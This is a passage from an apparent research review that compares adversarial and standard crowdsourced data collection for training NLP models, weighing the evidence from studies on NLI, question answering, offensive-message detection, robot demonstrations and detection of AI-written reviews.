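The lower survival rate is expected when people try to fool a model, because they look for hypotheses near the boundary between two labels, where other readers are more likely to disagree with them. The problem should also grow as the model improves, because genuine errors become rarer while mislabeled examples still count as errors. Shirali and colleagues prove a version of this for an idealized process in which part of the data has random labels. If that part is larger than the error the model would otherwise reach, a substantial share of the collected data soon consists of randomly labeled examples. Without label checks, the twenty-round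 experiment would probably have been much worse.

Checking removes hypotheses that careful readers disagree about as well as plain mistakes. It removed more from the dynamic group, so the two kinds of data being compared were filtered unequally. This is the right comparison for someone deciding how to build a dataset, because nobody would train on the unchecked examples. However, the results reflect adversarial writing combined with verification, not adversarial writing alone.

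After each round, the researchers retrained the dynamic group's model on the data gathered so far, and the workers faced the new version in the next round. The main practical reason for using so few paragraphs was that 55 new hypotheses per paragraph in each round let the model learn a noticeable amount between rounds. If the researchers had spread the same 550 hypotheses over 550 paragraphs, the model would have changed very little between rounds, and the dynamic group would in effect have been a second static group.

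### A test set written by the researchers

The main test set is the 979 examples that researchers wrote without a model in the loop, about 98 per paragraph. The study's crowdworkers wrote none of them, so no model benefits from having trained on other examples by the same writers. People scored 93.2% on this set.

The test is very close to the training data in one respect, because every example is about one of the same ten paragraphs. By the end, a model trained on any of the three datasets had seen roughly 700 hypotheses about each paragraph, so it had many chances to learn what the paragraph implies, which details cause confusion and which inferences readers reject. If a paragraph mentions that a bridge opened two years late, workers might write a dozen hypotheses about the delay. A model trained on them will be well prepared for a researcher's hypothesis about the same delay, but it won't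 necessarily be better at reasoning about dates in a new paragraph.

The expert test set is out-of-distribution only in a loose sense. Its writers and writing procedure differ from those of the training data, but its source text is the same. A good score means that a model can handle new hypotheses from new writers about familiar paragraphs. Most applications of NLI are harder, because the source text is also new every time.

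The test may also favor the adversarial groups in a subtler way. People who study NLI know which examples models tend to get wrong, so when they write a varied test, their examples may resemble the adversarial groups' more than a hurried worker's. This is speculation, and it wouldn't make the test unfair, since variety is arguably desirable. But it would make the test less representative of ordinary crowd-written hypotheses, on which standard data might do better, as it did in the question-answering trial.

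### Standard data led for four rounds

Wallace and colleagues measured accuracy on the expert test set as the three datasets grew. The standard data gave the best results for the first four rounds, but the order then changed. After 20 rounds, the model trained on the dynamic data reached 84.4% accuracy. Its error rate of 15.6% was 26% lower than the error rate with standard data, so accuracy with standard data must have been about 79%.

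The gap of about 5.5 points corresponds to about 54 of the 979 test examples. Training on the dynamic data instead of the standard data closed a little under two-fifths of the distance to the human score of 93.2%.

The choice of test examples is unlikely to explain a gap of this size. Wallace and colleagues used McNemar's test, which uses only the examples that one model gets right and the other gets wrong. The evidence for a gap would be weakest if the two models had no mistakes in common, because the number of such examples would then be as large as possible. In that case there would be about 360 of them, split roughly 207 to 153, and a fair coin would produce a split that uneven less than 1% of the time. This calculation doesn't account for chance in who the workers were or which ten paragraphs the researchers picked.

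The standard data was still ahead after four rounds, when each group had written 2,200 hypotheses, of which perhaps 1,400 to 1,500 survived the label checks. A project that could collect only that much data would have done better with ordinary writing. A researcher who stopped there would have reported that adversarial data was worse even on a test about the same paragraphs, which is roughly what shorter studies had concluded. Wallace and colleagues argue that the benefit depends on accumulating many rounds, because each one adds phenomena that the others missed and the task is covered only when they are combined. On this account, the first few adversarial rounds are narrow because they concentrate on whatever the first models got wrong, while ordinary hypotheses cover the basics of a paragraph from the start.

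The curves fit that account, but they also fit one less favorable to dynamic collection. By the end of round four, the standard group had already written about 220 hypotheses on each paragraph. A paragraph supports only so many obvious hypotheses, and workers who can't see what others have written will keep repeating them. The dynamic group's workers had a reason to avoid repetition, because a retrained model would already classify the obvious hypotheses correctly. The researchers found the dynamic examples more varied in vocabulary and syntax, which is compatible with either explanation. The standard data could have fallen behind mainly because its workers ran out of new things to write, which would happen far more slowly with thousands of premises.

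The number of examples also rises with the number of rounds, so the crossing after four rounds doesn't show whether the number of rounds matters in itself. The crossing could equally have come after two rounds of 1,100 hypotheses or eight of 275. Nie and colleagues ran fewer rounds but collected far more examples in each, so these curves don't show that their collection stopped too early.

### A smaller gain on another model

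Data collected by fooling RoBERTa might be especially good for training RoBERTa. To check this, the researchers also trained ALBERT, a related language model that no worker had tried to fool, on each of the three datasets.

| Model trained | Standard data | Static data | Dynamic data | Fewer errors with dynamic than with standard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | about 79% | | 84.4% | 26% |
| ALBERT | 83.1% | 84.6% | 85.8% | 16% |

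The order is what supporters of dynamic collection would predict, and dynamic data clearly helps a different model too. But ALBERT gained only 2.7 points from dynamic data, compared with about 5.5 for RoBERTa. ALBERT trained on standard data came within 1.3 points of RoBERTa trained on dynamic data. Switching from RoBERTa to ALBERT therefore improved the results with standard data by about four points, most of the gain RoBERTa got from switching to dynamic data.

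ALBERT may have gained less because some of the dynamic data corrects mistakes that RoBERTa makes and ALBERT doesn't. ALBERT also started from a higher score, with less room to improve, but its errors fell by only 16%, compared with 26% for RoBERTa, which suggests that the higher starting score doesn't fully explain the difference. The 16% figure is the better guide for anyone who plans to train a later model on the data, as most users of a published dataset do.

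The pattern differs from that in question answering, where BERT improved less than RoBERTa from training on questions that BERT had answered incorrectly. Those questions came from a single round against a fixed BERT model. The studies also differ in task and number of passages, so retraining is only one possible explanation for the contrast.

ALBERT's scores also allow a rough split of the gain. They rose 1.5 points from standard to static data and another 1.2 from static to dynamic data. So for a model other than the one in the loop, slightly more than half the gain came from having a model to fool, even one that was never retrained. The 1.2 points from retraining correspond to about 12 test examples. That difference would be statistically significant at the 5% level only if the two ALBERT models shared about nine in ten of their mistakes, which seems unlikely. There is fairly strong evidence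 that adversarial data beat standard data on these ten paragraphs, but only weak evidence that retraining made the data more useful to other models.

### No difference on HANS or new genres

Wallace and colleagues also tested the trained RoBERTa models on HANS, the diagnostic set for shortcuts such as relying on word overlap, and on the "mismatched" section of MultiNLI's evaluation data. Crowdworkers wrote that section in the standard way, about text from genres absent from MultiNLI's training data. All three models did about equally well on each established dataset, and no better than the starting model, which had not been trained on any of the new data.

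| Test set | Premises | Writers | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert test set | The same ten paragraphs | Researchers, with no model | 26% fewer errors with dynamic than with standard data |
| MultiNLI mismatched | New, from several genres | Crowdworkers, with no model | About the same for all three groups and the starting model |
| HANS | New, from templates | Researchers' templates | About the same for all three groups and the starting model |

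The results on HANS and MultiNLI deserve as much weight as the 26%, because these are the study's only tests on premises that the models hadn't trained on. On both, 20 rounds of dynamic collection did no better than 20 rounds of standard collection or no collection at all. Shirali and colleagues cite the study, together with the question-answering trial, as evidence that adversarial collection doesn't necessarily improve performance or robustness. That is a fair description of the results on these two tests, but it would be wrong for the expert test set.

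The starting model already matched the others on MultiNLI, and another seven thousand examples about ten paragraphs were unlikely to change the score much, regardless of who wrote them. It is reassuring that the dynamic data did no visible harm to performance on ordinary text, whereas in the question-answering trial, adding the questions that fooled BERT to existing data lowered RoBERTa's average by more than four points. However, the lack of harm may only reflect how little data was added.

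A small amount of data could plausibly have improved performance on HANS, because only 261 of MultiNLI's training examples contradict the word-overlap rule. An obvious way to fool an NLI model is to rearrange the words of the premise so that they mean something else, for instance by swapping who paid whom. A few hundred such hypotheses from the dynamic group would have at least doubled the evidence against the rule, and a model that generalized from them should have improved on HANS. Perhaps the workers rarely used this trick, or perhaps they did and RoBERTa learned the right answers for ten paragraphs but still applied the rule elsewhere.

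Another possibility is that the model may have improved without the test showing it. McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, trained BERT on MultiNLI 100 times, changing only the order of the examples and the initial weights of the final classifier. The 100 copies scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on MultiNLI's development set. On non-entailed HANS examples where the hypothesis reuses the premise's words in a different order, they scored from 5% to 55%. On sentences that swap subject and object, the range was 0% to 66%.

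That category is one of six equally sized categories in HANS, so a 50-point swing in it moves the overall score by about eight points. Two training runs on identical data could differ by that much. Wallace and colleagues give no figures for the comparison on HANS and MultiNLI, so it is hard to judge how close "about the same" is. If they trained each model only a few times, they could have missed a real improvement of several points on HANS. RoBERTa may vary less than BERT from run to run, but the HANS result is best treated as weak evidence that there is no effect.

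MultiNLI scores are much steadier. McCoy and colleagues measured a spread of 1.2 points on the "matched" section, whose genres occur in the training data, and the mismatched section probably behaves similarly. A benefit close to the 5.5 points on the expert test set would almost certainly have been visible in these scores. The study therefore gives good reason to think that the advantage of dynamic data mostly or entirely disappeared once the premises changed. It supports the claim that adversarial rounds find more of what there is to learn about a given set of texts, but not that a model trained this way will generalize better to other texts. The 26% is often easy to mistake for evidence of better generalization.

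### Can ten paragraphs stand in for a large dataset?

Wallace and colleagues defend the small scale as a way to study how dynamic collection behaves in the long run, after the model has improved many times. Doing this for NLI in general would take an enormous dataset, because a model that already has hundreds of thousands of examples improves slowly. A model improves quickly on ten paragraphs, so 20 small rounds can reach stages that would take a full-sized project years.

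If the experiment is accepted as a scale model of a full-sized project, the expert test set is the right test. A full-sized project would collect data on the kinds of text its users care about and be judged on them. In the scale model, the ten paragraphs represent those kinds of text, while HANS and MultiNLI represent text the project never covered. Flat scores on HANS and MultiNLI would then count against the method no more than a failure to improve on poetry would count against a model trained on news.

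The ten-paragraph dataset is a flawed scale model because large datasets differ from it in more than size. SNLI's workers wrote three hypotheses per premise, compared with 1,100 here. A model trained on SNLI can't learn its premises one at a time and has to find regularities that carry over to the new premises in the test set. The ten-paragraph dataset doesn't test this kind of generalization. It therefore covers the part of the problem where adversarial data did well but omits the part where, judging by MultiNLI, such data made no difference.

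Repetition is another weakness in the analogy. Using only ten paragraphs probably exaggerates the advantage of dynamic collection, because standard workers with thousands of premises would take much longer to run out of new things to write. Some of the advantage is real, though. The annotation artifacts in SNLI show that ordinary workers reuse the same devices even when the premise changes, although this is a milder problem than repeating the same inference about the same sentence.

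Scaling up would also be expensive. Collecting as many hypotheses per paragraph for 1,000 paragraphs would require 1.1 million hypotheses in each group before verification, and each verified example cost about twice as much in the dynamic group as in the standard one. A real project would have to collect far fewer hypotheses per paragraph, which would bring it closer to the conditions of the first four rounds, when standard data performed better.

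Running more rounds might not help either. Shirali and colleagues prove that in their idealized process, the first three rounds can bring a large improvement, but further improvement isn't guaranteed. They also simulated the process on SNLI by repeatedly giving more weight to the examples that the latest model got wrong. Even when all the models voted together, the error never fell to zero, although they had chosen the examples so that a perfect score was possible. These simulations suggest that another round won't necessarily bring improvement, but no people wrote examples for them, so they can't reproduce the main attraction of dynamic collection, which is that workers think of new kinds of examples.

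The stand-in argument could be tested more directly with existing data. tasksource's *dadc-limit-nli*, a public copy of the dataset, includes all three groups' examples with their round numbers, along with the expert test set. Researchers could train on eight of the paragraphs, test on the expert examples for the other two, and repeat until every paragraph had been left out once. Each pair of paragraphs has only about 200 expert examples, but the five runs together would use all 979. If the dynamic data still led to about a quarter fewer errors on paragraphs left out of training, the case for using ten paragraphs as a stand-in would be much stronger. If the gap mostly disappeared, the 26% reduction would be largely due to familiarity with those ten paragraphs.

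## Comparisons with partial controls

Several other projects compare the two kinds of data while holding only some conditions fixed. They are weaker evidence than a randomized trial, but they cover models in the loop that vary widely in strength, tasks other than question answering and inference, and adversaries who aren't crowdworkers. Adversarial data looks better in most of them than it did in the trial by Kaushik and colleagues, partly because of the choice of tests and probably also because some of these projects kept the examples that failed to fool the model.

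### Weak and strong models in the loop

Bartolo and colleagues collected 10,000 training questions against each of three models: BiDAF, BERT and RoBERTa. All three had been trained on SQuAD and had F1 scores of 77.5, 90.3 and 93.6 on its validation questions. For comparison, the researchers drew 10,000 SQuAD questions about the same passages. The four training sets match in size and subject matter, but not in workers, pay or screening.

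The table gives RoBERTa's F1 after training on each set, averaged over ten runs.

| Test set | SQuAD questions | Written against BiDAF | Written against BERT | Written against RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | 82.8 | 80.0 | 75.1 | 72.1 |
| Natural Questions | 62.8 | 66.9 | 63.6 | 61.6 |
| DROP | 39.4 | 55.4 | 52.6 | 51.2 |
| Adversarial, against BiDAF | 53.8 | 64.3 | 60.7 | 57.1 |
| Adversarial, against BERT | 34.0 | 51.5 | 49.8 | 49.5 |
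| Adversarial, against RoBERTa | 22.1 | 39.9 | 38.8 | 41.0 |

Scores on ordinary questions are lower when the training set was collected against a stronger adversary. On SQuAD's own test questions, training on the BiDAF set lowers the score by 2.8 points, the BERT set by 7.7 and the RoBERTa set by 10.7. On Natural Questions, the BiDAF set raises the score by 4.1 points and the BERT set by 0.8, while the RoBERTa set lowers it by 1.2.

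The most likely reason is that only questions that the model answers incorrectly enter the dataset. BiDAF failed to give the exact answer to 34.5% of SQuAD's validation questions, and RoBERTa to 13.1%. The share of ordinary questions that would pass the filter against each model is lower than these figures, because the filter counts near misses as correct.

Workers also seem to have written less typical questions against RoBERTa than against BiDAF. They beat BiDAF 59.4% of the time and RoBERTa 44.0% of the time, a much smaller drop than in the models' error rates on ordinary questions.

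Mislabeled questions could add to the effect. People other than the question writers could answer fewer of the questions written against stronger models, and Bartolo and colleagues removed individual unanswerable questions only from the validation and test sets. A mismatch between RoBERTa and questions chosen to fool it is a less convincing explanation. BERT's scores on SQuAD fall in the same order, from 82.7 with SQuAD training data to 80.6, 75.7 and 71.7. BERT therefore did worse when trained on questions chosen to fool RoBERTa than on questions chosen to fool BERT.

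Using a stronger adversary added little benefit. On the questions written against RoBERTa, training on the BiDAF set gave 39.9, only 1.1 points less than training on questions written against RoBERTa itself. The BiDAF set gave the best results on the other two adversarial tests and on DROP. BiDAF, the oldest and weakest of the three models, would therefore have been the best one to put in the loop for a team training on 10,000 adversarial questions alone.

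When the researchers trained BiDAF on adversarial questions instead of SQuAD questions, its F1 on SQuAD fell from 54.3 to about 20, and its scores on the adversarial tests barely improved.

The choice of adversary has a different effect when the adversarial questions are added to all of SQuAD. RoBERTa scored 86.3 on the SQuAD test after training on SQuAD alone, and between 86.5 and 86.7 after training on SQuAD plus any one of the three adversarial sets. The RoBERTa set gave the best results on all three adversarial tests. On the hardest test, the score rose from 26.7 with SQuAD alone to 42.4 with the BiDAF set added and 45.9 with the RoBERTa set added.

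Bartolo and colleagues correctly note that augmentation brought no noticeable decline on SQuAD, but SQuAD supplied most of the training data, so it is the test least likely to reveal harm. In the randomized trial, adding fooling questions did far more harm on outside test sets than on held-out searches. *Beat the AI* gives no results for the mixed training sets on Natural Questions or DROP, and it includes no model trained on SQuAD plus 10,000 more standard questions.

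### Why the results look kinder than the trial's

*Beat the AI* and the randomized trial both trained a RoBERTa model on a set of about 10,000 questions that fooled BERT, so their results can be compared. The figures below are changes in exact match when fooling questions replace standard ones.

| Test set | *Beat the AI* | Randomized trial |
|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | −9.1 | −6.4 |
| DROP | +17.2 | +9.7 |
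| Natural Questions | +1.9 | −6.3 |

The two studies agree about SQuAD and DROP and disagree only about Natural Questions. *Beat the AI* gives a more favorable impression of adversarial data, and much of that comes from its choice of tests. It has two test sets from other projects, DROP and Natural Questions. Workers wrote DROP's questions against BiDAF, and DROP was the only outside test set in Kaushik and colleagues' trial that favored fooling questions. If Kaushik and colleagues had reported only DROP and Natural Questions, their average gain would have been 1.7 points.

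The RoBERTa baseline for Natural Questions in *Beat the AI* is odd. RoBERTa is usually the stronger model, but after training on the 10,000 SQuAD questions it reached an F1 of only 62.8, compared with 68.2 for BERT. Its ten runs also varied far more than usual, with a standard deviation of 3.1 points. BERT's scores are probably more reliable. BERT scored 69.8 with the BiDAF set, 65.7 with the BERT set and 62.4 with the RoBERTa set. Compared with its SQuAD baseline, it therefore gained 1.6 points with the weakest adversary's set and lost 2.5 and 5.8 points with the stronger ones. Most of the apparent disagreement with the trial disappears when BERT's scores are used.

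The researchers also tuned each model on validation questions from the same dataset as the test. They did this for all four training sets, so it doesn't favor any of them, but it may hide some of the harm that would appear on text the models weren't tuned for.

*Beat the AI* screened its workers more strictly than SQuAD did, so better writers could explain some of the remaining gap. Careful writers would improve a training set whatever they were asked to write. The data is not enough to estimate how much this mattered.

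Adversary strength doesn't explain the gap. The trial's BERT had an exact match of 32.5 on standard questions, compared with 82.7 on SQuAD for the BERT in *Beat the AI*. As the weaker adversary, it should have let more ordinary questions through its filter, yet fooling questions still lowered performance by about six points in the trial. A model's performance on standard questions is therefore an imperfect guide to how much harm its filter will do.

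### Keeping the questions that fail to fool

*Models in the Loop* tested adversarial writing almost without the filter. Its researchers randomly assigned workers to groups, gave every group passages from the same pool and paid the same base rate. Workers in the adversarial groups also earned a bonus for each question the model got wrong. Each group supplied 2,000 questions that had passed a check by three other workers. These controls are close to those of the 2021 trial. The main limits are that the training sets are small and each condition has only one.

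The model in the loop was a large ELECTRA model trained on SQuAD, the *Beat the AI* questions and machine-written adversarial questions. It was the best model on the Dynabench platform at the time. Only 1.86% of the adversarial group's questions fooled it, compared with 0.63% of the standard group's.

The project was mainly about annotation assistants, which are models that suggest a question after a worker highlights an answer. The worker can accept, edit or ignore the suggestion. One standard group used an assistant that offered the questions ELECTRA answered worst, but workers in that group were not asked to fool a model. The table gives F1 for new ELECTRA models trained on three of the datasets.

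| | Standard | Adversarial | Standard, with hard suggestions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions that fooled the model | 0.63% | 1.86% | 4.02% |
| SQuAD | 85.7 | 85.0 | 84.7 |
| Adversarial, against BiDAF | 43.5 | 53.0 | 45.5 |
| Adversarial, against BERT | 28.3 | 34.2 | 26.1 |
| Adversarial, against RoBERTa | 21.1 | 26.9 | 20.0 |
| Average over MRQA sets | 52.0 | 58.8 | 54.3 |

Training on adversarial data lowered the SQuAD score by 0.7 points and raised the average on the MRQA sets by 6.8 points. The trial by Kaushik and colleagues had found losses on nearly the same collection. DROP can't account for the difference. If the average covers the 12 sets used in that trial, even a 20-point rise on DROP would raise it by less than two points.

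Unlike the trial, this comparison includes a training set of adversarial questions chosen without regard to whether they fooled the model. The workers were trying to fool ELECTRA, but almost none of these questions did. ELECTRA was also far stronger than the models in *Beat the AI*, so using a strong adversary evidently doesn't have to lower performance on SQuAD by ten points. The drop seems to come mostly from discarding the questions that a strong model answers correctly.

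Results from the group with hard suggestions support the same conclusion. Its questions fooled the model more than twice as often as the adversarial group's, but they were worse training data on all five measures. Trying to fool the model apparently improved the questions in a way the fooling rate doesn't measure. Perhaps workers think harder about each question when they can win a bonus, or avoid repeating themselves when the model keeps answering correctly.

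The size of the gain is still uncertain. The researchers warn that adversarial data tends to help more when there is little of it. Two thousand questions is under a fifth of what each group contributed in the trial, so the gap might well shrink or reverse with a larger dataset. Wallace and colleagues found the opposite pattern in their ten-paragraph NLI experiment, where standard data was ahead at first, so there is no general rule about dataset size to draw from either study. Each condition also had only one dataset, so a few unusually good writers could have helped the adversarial group.

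Assistants also helped people who were trying to fool the model. The best of these settings beat plain adversarial collection by up to 6.1 F1 points and raised the fooling rate more than fivefold. The researchers tried 20 settings in all, so picking out the best results will somewhat overstate the benefit.

### Replacing standard examples in natural language inference

Nie and colleagues also kept the examples that their models got right. Across their three rounds, the model disagreed with the writer on 18.5% of examples, so most of the 162,865 training examples are failed attempts to fool it. They replaced part of a standard training set with this data and kept the total size the same, once using a reduced standard set and once using all of SNLI and MultiNLI, about 943,000 examples. The figures are RoBERTa's accuracy on development data.

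| Training data | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | SNLI | MultiNLI matched | MultiNLI mismatched |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reduced set, all standard | 45.1 | 26.1 | 27.1 | 92.5 | 89.8 | 89.7 |
| Reduced set, part adversarial | 72.6 | 42.9 | 42.0 | 92.3 | 90.3 | 89.6 |
| Full set, all standard | 48.0 | 24.8 | 31.1 | 93.2 | 90.8 | 90.6 |
| Full set, part adversarial | 73.3 | 42.4 | 40.5 | 93.3 | 90.8 | 90.7 |

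With the full set, the swap raised accuracy by 25.3 points on the first adversarial round, 17.6 on the second and 9.4 on the third. Nie and colleagues write that it also improved SNLI and MultiNLI, but those changes range from −0.2 to +0.5 points, so it is safer to say that the scores barely changed.

No change is still a fairly good result for the adversarial data, because SNLI and MultiNLI favor the kind of standard examples that Nie and colleagues removed. Losing about a sixth of the standard examples did no visible harm. But the model still had 780,000 of them and may not have needed the rest. A third version that removed the same examples without replacing them would make the experiment more informative.

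The gains on the adversarial rounds are also hard to interpret because the researchers matched the training data only on size. SNLI's premises are short image captions, while the new premises are passages of several sentences, mostly from Wikipedia in the first two rounds. Some of the gain must come from training on longer premises, which ordinary hypotheses about the same passages would also have provided. In the question-answering trial, standard questions similarly produced most of the gain on fooling questions.

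RoBERTa trained on the adversarial data alone reached about 86% on both sections of MultiNLI, compared with about 91% after training on nearly six times as many standard examples. BERT trained on the standard examples also reached about 86%. RoBERTa's drop on SNLI was larger, from 92.6% to 83.5%. Transfer in the other direction was much worse. RoBERTa trained on standard data scored 47.6% on the first adversarial round and below chance (33%) on the other two. Those tests contain only examples that fooled a model, and the two later rounds used RoBERTa models, so the low scores are partly due to how the examples were selected.

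The results on diagnostic sets are more revealing. Nie and colleagues tested models on the NLI stress tests, which use templates and edited examples to target one weakness at a time. Adding the adversarial data to SNLI, MultiNLI and a fact-checking dataset raised RoBERTa's accuracy on numerical reasoning from 62.1% to 80.6%, and on antonyms by four to five points. Accuracy rose by at most 0.3 points on negation and fell by about half a point on word overlap. The training sets differ in size, but extra general data would be unlikely to improve numerical reasoning so much without also improving accuracy on word overlap.

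A linguist labeled 38% of the first round's development examples and 32% of the second's as involving numerical or quantitative reasoning. So the model improved outside its training distribution on this kind of reasoning, the weakness that the workers had exploited most. Wallace and colleagues likewise saw no gain on HANS, which also tests word overlap.

In samples of equal size, Nie and colleagues found that examples that had fooled the model, and whose labels other people had confirmed, were much more valuable for training than unverified examples. The unverified examples had not fooled the model, and in later rounds, training on them alone gave results no better than chance. In the question answering trial, fooling questions had no such advantage, even on adversarial tests. In Nie and colleagues' comparison, though, only the fooling examples had confirmed labels, so mislabeled examples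 may account for a good part of the difference.

### Offensive messages and one-sided adversaries

A comparison in content moderation shows more clearly how adversarial data can do harm. In *Build it Break it Fix it for Dialogue Safety*, Dinan, Humeau and colleagues (2019) first trained a BERT classifier to detect offensive messages, using about 115,000 labeled comments by Wikipedia editors. Adversarial workers then wrote messages that they considered offensive but the classifier labeled safe. The task was a game in which workers had two tries to earn each point, and points did not affect their pay. The researchers retrained the classifier after each round of 1,000 messages and stopped at 3,000. In rounds two and three, a message had to fool both the original classifier and the latest one.

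A standard group also wrote 3,000 offensive messages, under the same instructions except that they had no classifier to beat. The researchers added nine safe examples from friendly conversations between strangers for every offensive message in both sets. They used the same number of messages and the same model for both groups, but don't say whether they assigned workers to the groups at random.

The scores below are F1 for the offensive class, calculated over messages instead of words. Each cell lists the standard model's score first, then the adversarial model's.

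| Test set | Before new data | 1,000 messages | 2,000 messages | 3,000 messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia comments | 83.3 | 80.6 / 81.3 | 81.1 / 78.9 | 82.1 / 78.0 |
| Standard messages | 68.1 | 83.3 / 83.0 | 85.8 / 85.3 | 88.0 / 83.7 |
| Adversarial messages | 0.0 | 27.4 / 40.6 | 41.7 / 55.5 | 41.8 / 67.6 |

After one round, the two models did about equally well on ordinary text, and the adversarial one was far better on adversarial messages. By the third round, the adversarial model was 4.1 points behind on Wikipedia comments and 4.3 behind on standard messages. The classifier had also become much harder to fool, with workers earning an average of 4.56 points out of five in the first round and 1.6 in the third. This resembles the pattern in *Beat the AI*, where stronger adversaries produced data that transferred less well to ordinary questions. In the NLI experiment with ten paragraphs,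 by contrast, the adversarial groups pulled ahead in later rounds, though the test was about those same paragraphs.

The final adversarial model did worse than the standard model on Wikipedia comments because it wrongly flagged more harmless ones. It found 86% of the offensive comments, compared with 82% for the standard model, but only 71% of the comments it flagged were offensive, compared with 82% of those the standard model flagged. For every 100 offensive comments in the test set, the adversarial model wrongly flagged about 35 harmless ones, and the standard model about 18.

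One would expect this result from a one-sided task. Workers could win only by writing offensive messages that looked safe, and nobody wrote safe messages that looked offensive. The new data therefore contained thousands of subtle insults, with only pleasant small talk as a contrast. Dinan and colleagues set each model's decision threshold on validation messages of the same kind as its training data. A threshold that flags too much produces few false positives when the safe messages are so mild, but many among argumentative Wikipedia editors. Resetting the threshold could probably undo some of the damage.

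A later German dataset supports this explanation. For *Improving Adversarial Data Collection by Supporting Annotators*, Goldzycher, Röttger and Schneider (2024) had workers fool a classifier into labeling hateful text as not hateful and harmless text as hateful. They had no standard group, but they compared 800 examples from each of four rounds. One of their tests was HateCheck, a diagnostic set that includes neutral sentences about protected groups. The original classifier labeled 36% of those sentences correctly and the rest as hateful.

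Adding 800 freely written examples from the first round, about half of them hateful, raised that figure to 82%. Adding 800 from the second round, 74% of them hateful, lowered it to 4%. The second round consisted mostly of adversarial examples translated from English, so the rounds differ in more than their mix of labels. Goldzycher and colleagues nonetheless blame the high share of hate speech for the drop, and the size of the swing makes that plausible.

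The other rounds used newspaper sentences that the classifier had wrongly flagged and small edits that reversed an example's label. Used alone, 800 examples from one round changed the overall HateCheck score by between −2.1 and +2.8 points, whereas a mixture of 800 from all four rounds raised it by 9.8 points, about four-fifths of the gain from the full training set of 7,701 examples. Scores on ordinary web data dropped slightly after the researchers added the second round.

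### Paying workers for useful examples

All of these schemes reward a worker for making the model fail, whether or not training on the example improves the model. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2017) tried a different incentive, Mechanical Turker Descent, in *Mastering the Dungeon*. In a text adventure game, each worker trains a dragon to follow commands. The worker plays out up to four actions, such as taking off a helmet and putting it on a bed, then writes the command that should produce them. The interface shows whether the current model already gets the example right.

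At the end of a round, the researchers train a separate model for each of 30 workers, using that worker's examples plus everything from earlier rounds. They test it mainly on the other workers' examples, and the workers with the best models win a bonus. The researchers then add everyone's examples to the shared pool. An easy example doesn't improve a worker's model, and it raises competitors' scores because their models get it right. An impossibly hard or mislabeled example doesn't help either, because the worker's own model is trained on it. Workers do best with examples somewhat beyond what the model can already do.

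Yang and colleagues held spending fixed, which is rare in this literature. They paid a standard group the same total over five rounds as the competitors received, including bonuses, and recruited new workers for it so that nobody would use tricks learned in the game. They report that competitive collection produced better agents than standard collection with both model designs they tried, and they attribute this to the engaging format and the match between the examples and the model's ability.

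This supports showing workers what a model can do, but only partly supports rewarding them for its errors, because the scheme changed the bonus, the competition and the feedback together. The language was also limited to a game with 15 types of action, so the results are little evidence of how such data would transfer to text from elsewhere. Still, the scheme's incentive penalizes the narrow and mislabeled examples that a bonus for fooling the model encourages.

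### Disturbing a robot demonstration

All the comparisons that used human writers trained models designed in 2020 or earlier, which are much smaller than current language models. Two recent experiments used newer models, but neither had crowdworkers write text to fool one.

In *Adversarial Data Collection*, Huang, Liao and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned π0, a robot control model, to pick up fruit and put it on a plate. In standard collection, an operator steered the robot with the objects near the middle of the table. In adversarial collection, a second person moved the fruit or the plate or changed the instruction mid-attempt, so the operator had to recover. The standard set had 120 episodes and 90,000 video frames, while the adversarial set had 80 longer episodes and 96,000 frames.

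With objects spread across a table of normal height, the model trained on disturbed demonstrations succeeded in every attempt, and the model trained on standard demonstrations succeeded in none. When a person moved the objects during the test, the first model succeeded in 88% of attempts and the second again in none. A model trained on about a fifth of the disturbed data averaged 65% success over a mix of still and disturbed tests, compared with 24% for the model trained on the full standard set.

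These differences are too large to be due to chance, even with only ten attempts per task, but they mostly show that the robot learned what it had practiced. Only the adversarial demonstrations included objects in varied places, tables of varied height and sudden changes. A fairer comparison would have used standard demonstrations in which the fruit started each episode in a new spot, to separate the value of variety from that of disturbing someone in the middle of a task.

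Placing a kiwi, which neither group had practiced, is a stricter test of generalization. With objects in their usual position, both models placed the kiwi in every attempt at two table heights and in none at the third. The adversarial model did better on this task only when the objects were elsewhere on the table. Huang and colleagues also blanked out one of the robot's cameras, a fault that neither training set included. The adversarial model then succeeded in 55% of attempts and the standard one in none. This is better evidence of robustness, but Huang and colleagues don't report whether the objects were in their usual position, and the standard model failed whenever they were elsewhere, even with all its cameras working.

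The experiment also lacks a model in the loop. The second person made the task harder for the human operator without seeing what the robot's model would get wrong, so the method can't concentrate the data on one model's mistakes, which appears to be how adversarial collection did harm in question answering. The method is closer to asking people to collect varied and difficult examples than to asking them to fool a model.

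### A machine as the adversary

*PeerReveal* (Li, Duarte and Li, 2026) is closer to the usual arrangement but replaces the crowdworkers with a language model. Its detector sorts reviews of scientific papers into three classes: human-written, human-written and then reworded by AI, and AI-generated. The researchers trained Qwen3.5-9B to write reviews that several detectors would misclassify, then trained their own detector further on those reviews.

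To check whether the benefit came just from more data, they had the same language model, before its adversarial training, write an equal number of reviews with ordinary prompts. Both versions of the detector started from the same checkpoint. The score is macro-F1, the mean of the three classes' F1 scores, over three training runs.

| Additional training data | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|
| None | 71.0 |
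| Ordinary reviews | 72.4 |
| Adversarial reviews | 81.2 |

Both conditions use the same amount of data and the same underlying writer, and the 8.8-point gap is several times the variation between runs. Few of the human comparisons are this well controlled. However, the ordinary reviews were at a disadvantage because the detector had little to learn from them. They came from the same kind of prompts as many of the 36,152 reviews already in the training set. In the question-answering trial, by contrast, standard crowdworkers wrote a kind of question that the existing data didn't contain.

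The test set also favors the adversarial data, because Li and colleagues built it by automatically searching for ways to produce reviews that other detectors would misclassify. The methods they found were not in the training data, so the gain is more than memorization, but it still belongs with the gains on other adversarial tests.

Li and colleagues also ran the detectors on two benchmarks from other groups, PeerPrism and one by Saha and colleagues (2026). These results compare training with and without the adversarial reviews, but don't include a version with extra ordinary reviews. The table includes two other detectors that they trained on the same data, a RoBERTa classifier and an earlier system called Sem-Detect.

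| Change in macro-F1 | Adversarial test set | Saha and colleagues | PeerPrism |
|---|---|---|---|
| PeerReveal | +11.9 | +4.9 | +2.3 |
| RoBERTa | +14.0 | −0.1 | +5.0 |
| Sem-Detect | +4.7 | −2.3 | −1.4 |

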